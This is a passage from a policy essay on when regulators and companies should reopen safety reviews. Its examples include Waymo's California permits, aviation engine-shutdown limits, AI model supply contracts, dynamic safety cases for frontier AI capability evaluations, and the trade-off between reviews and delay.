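Even so, a new attestation would probably not have prevented those incidents. Waymo's cars had driven on freeways before, so the company could easily have shown 30 days of experience, and 30 days on the road can pass without a lane closure. Evidence about lane closures themselves would have been more useful. For example, if the cars had handled 300 varied closures without entering one, Waymo could have been 95% confident, by the rule of three, that their failure rate at such closures was below 1%.

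The airport rules in Baker's proposal are a better model. For each additional airport, a company would have to state that its approved safety plan fully covers the risks there, or update the plan. Unlike a count of days, a similar rule for freeways would make a company consider whether its old assumptions still hold.

The safety plan reviews also have a gap. When Waymo applied to expand to more of California, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, and cited the blackout. Commission staff ruled the objection outside the scope of the review because the DMV is responsible for safe driving and wider policy belongs in the Commission's rulemaking. Waymo had argued that the blackout did not belong in that rulemaking either.

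Staff nevertheless asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions. The company described its incident response teams and other measures, and staff approved the expansion in August. The DMV had approved the same expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. Without the second review, the state would have had no occasion during the application process to ask what Waymo had learned from the blackout.

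### Engines that shut down too often

The most direct reason to reopen a policy is that a measured result has passed a set limit, because the duty then applies whatever the cause. US aviation rules have had such a trigger since 2007. They let airlines fly some twin-engine aircraft far from any airport, on the assumption that engines rarely fail. For flights of up to 120 minutes from the nearest adequate airport, an airline must comprehensively review its operations if its engines shut down in flight more than 0.05 times per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months. It must report its investigation and any corrective action to the regulator within 30 days.

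An airline with ten such aircraft, whose engines each run 4,000 hours a year, would log 80,000 engine-hours a year. Four shutdowns in that time would be exactly at the limit, and a fifth would trigger the review. An airline with 100 aircraft flown as much could have 40 shutdowns without triggering it. Because the limit is a rate, the airline doesn't have to revise it as the fleet grows.

Small fleets get more false alarms. With two aircraft, a single shutdown exceeds the limit. If the true rate were an acceptable 0.02, this airline would have a 27% chance of a review in any year, compared with about 2% for the airline with ten aircraft. The sequential tests used in monitoring could reduce this problem, but they would make the rule more complicated.

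A regulator can set such a limit only if it can find out how often the events happen. Aircraft engine shutdowns are almost always noticed, but robotaxi companies refuse to publish how often their remote staff intervene. Senator Markey's office (2026) also found that the connection delay between cars and remote staff varied between companies, and concluded that each company decides for itself how much delay is unsafe. Markey plans legislation that would set standards for this delay and impose reporting requirements.

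California is closer to having a usable measure because robotaxi companies already report stoppage events to the Commission every quarter. The Commission could require a review if stops per 1,000 trips exceeded a set limit. Waymo claims its fleet's stoppage data is confidential, so the public might learn that a review had begun but be unable to check whether it should have begun earlier.

### What a contract can add

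Contracts can fill some of these gaps, because the parties don't need to wait for a law. Waymo told the Commission that permits and related contracts with each airport typically govern its service there. An airport could use such a contract to cap daily pick-ups and require new evidence before raising the cap.

An organisation that rents an AI model could demand notice before each update and continued access to the old version, so that it can rerun its pilot cases on both versions before switching. The EU AI Act partly supports this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs.

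However, contracts mainly protect the parties that sign them. A shop and its software supplier may both profit from faster refunds, and neither has to care much about honest customers the filter wrongly blocks. A small customer of a large AI company is also unlikely to persuade it to change its standard terms.

### Safety arguments that reopen themselves

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Companies in other industries usually write it before deployment and seldom revise it. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which use measurements taken during operation to check whether the argument still holds.

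Cârlan and colleagues apply this idea to advanced AI models in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They link claims to safety performance indicators, a tool from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator has a limit, and when the indicator crosses it, the linked claim no longer counts as supported. Software then helps find the parts of the argument that need revision.

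Their example is an argument that a model isn't capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It builds on a template by Goemans and colleagues (2024), which identifies ways someone could misuse the model, derives test tasks from them, specifies the conditions of the tests and then considers the results. The indicators and limits below are invented to show how the links could work:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit that reopens the claim |
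|---|---|---|
| The company knows the main ways to misuse the model | Confirmed attacks of a kind not on its list | One |
| The test tasks are as hard as real attacks | Real attacks that succeed although the model fails the matching task | One |
| The tests bring out the model's full ability | Extra tasks that outside testers solve with the same model | More than 5% of tasks |
| The model fails nearly all the tasks | Tasks solved in any test | More than 10% |

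Suppose the company's own test finds that the model solves three of 50 tasks, or 6%. All four claims hold, and the company releases the model. Two months later, outside researchers give the same model better software tools, and it solves 14 of the 50. The model hasn't changed, so a rule about modifications would not apply. But its score is now 28%, which is 22 percentage points higher than in the company's test, so the last two claims fail. The main claim depends on them and loses its support. The company now has to restrict the model, add other protections or find a new argument for why the risk is acceptable.

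The links also show what kind of work is needed. If criminals used the model for an attack that isn't on the list, the old test results could still be correct but would no longer be enough. The company would have to write new tasks, because the old ones don't test for this attack.

An ordinary list of triggers can also detect these events, but it may not record which decisions relied on the failed assumption. Many of the policies in the earlier cases could have benefited from such a record. For example, a safety case for Claude Code's auto mode could record that the 89% catch rate depends on the classifier and the agent's model, so that a new version of either would prompt a review of the claim.

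Indicators protect only against the failure of assumptions that somebody wrote down. No workload indicator would have shown that Robodebt's averaging rule was unlawful. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument still has to be correct, especially for severe risks. Their system is a research proposal, so a company that adopts it can ignore a failed indicator unless a regulator or contract requires it to respond.

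### Paperwork, avoidance and delay

Critics of mandatory review worry that it becomes routine paperwork. California's exemptions support this concern, because staff repeatedly processed requests that nobody disputed. But those requests concerned windscreen wipers, so there was little to discover. Reviews of human checking can reveal much more, provided that they require a new measurement. Otherwise a manager can sign last year's statement again without running a seeded test, which might show that checking has become worse.

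Size limits also encourage disputes about how to count users. The online fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act, arguing that only users who saw offers from outside sellers should count. That method gave a total of about 30 million users, below the threshold, while the European Commission counted about 83 million. In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando because the company could not show which users had seen those offers. The ruling gives companies a reason to count precisely, since a company that can't separate its users has to count them all.

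Companies can also avoid material-change rules. A provider under the EU AI Act can describe its system's purpose so broadly that few later uses count as new, or list many possible changes in advance. The FDA tries to prevent this by asking for a limited number of specific changes, each with its own tests. A convincing test is hard to write for a change described only as "general improvements".

The most serious objection to required reviews is that they can delay changes that make a system safer. California's reviews of Waymo's updated safety plans took 42 days in 2024, 54 days in 2025 and 198 days in 2026. The 2026 review took longer partly because staff asked for more information. Supporters of the 2026 expansion, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, argued that more robotaxis could reduce collisions. If they are right, a slow review of an expansion also delays that reduction.

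How long a review should take depends on what it can find. Suppose a software update would prevent two collisions a month, but one update in 20 contains a hidden fault that would cause 20 collisions before anyone noticed. A review that always finds the fault prevents an average of one collision per update. If the review delays the update by two months, four collisions happen that the update would have prevented, so the review does more harm than good. A one-week review is worthwhile because the delay allows only about half a collision on average.

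Change control plans reduce the delay because the regulator agrees to the tests before the maker has the update. A regulator can also let a service continue during the review. Baker's proposal would have given companies that already served airports 30 days to submit an updated safety plan and let them keep driving while staff read it. This is suitable when a service has a good record and the regulator can stop it quickly. It would be a poor choice for the freeways, where Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes even after one round of corrections.
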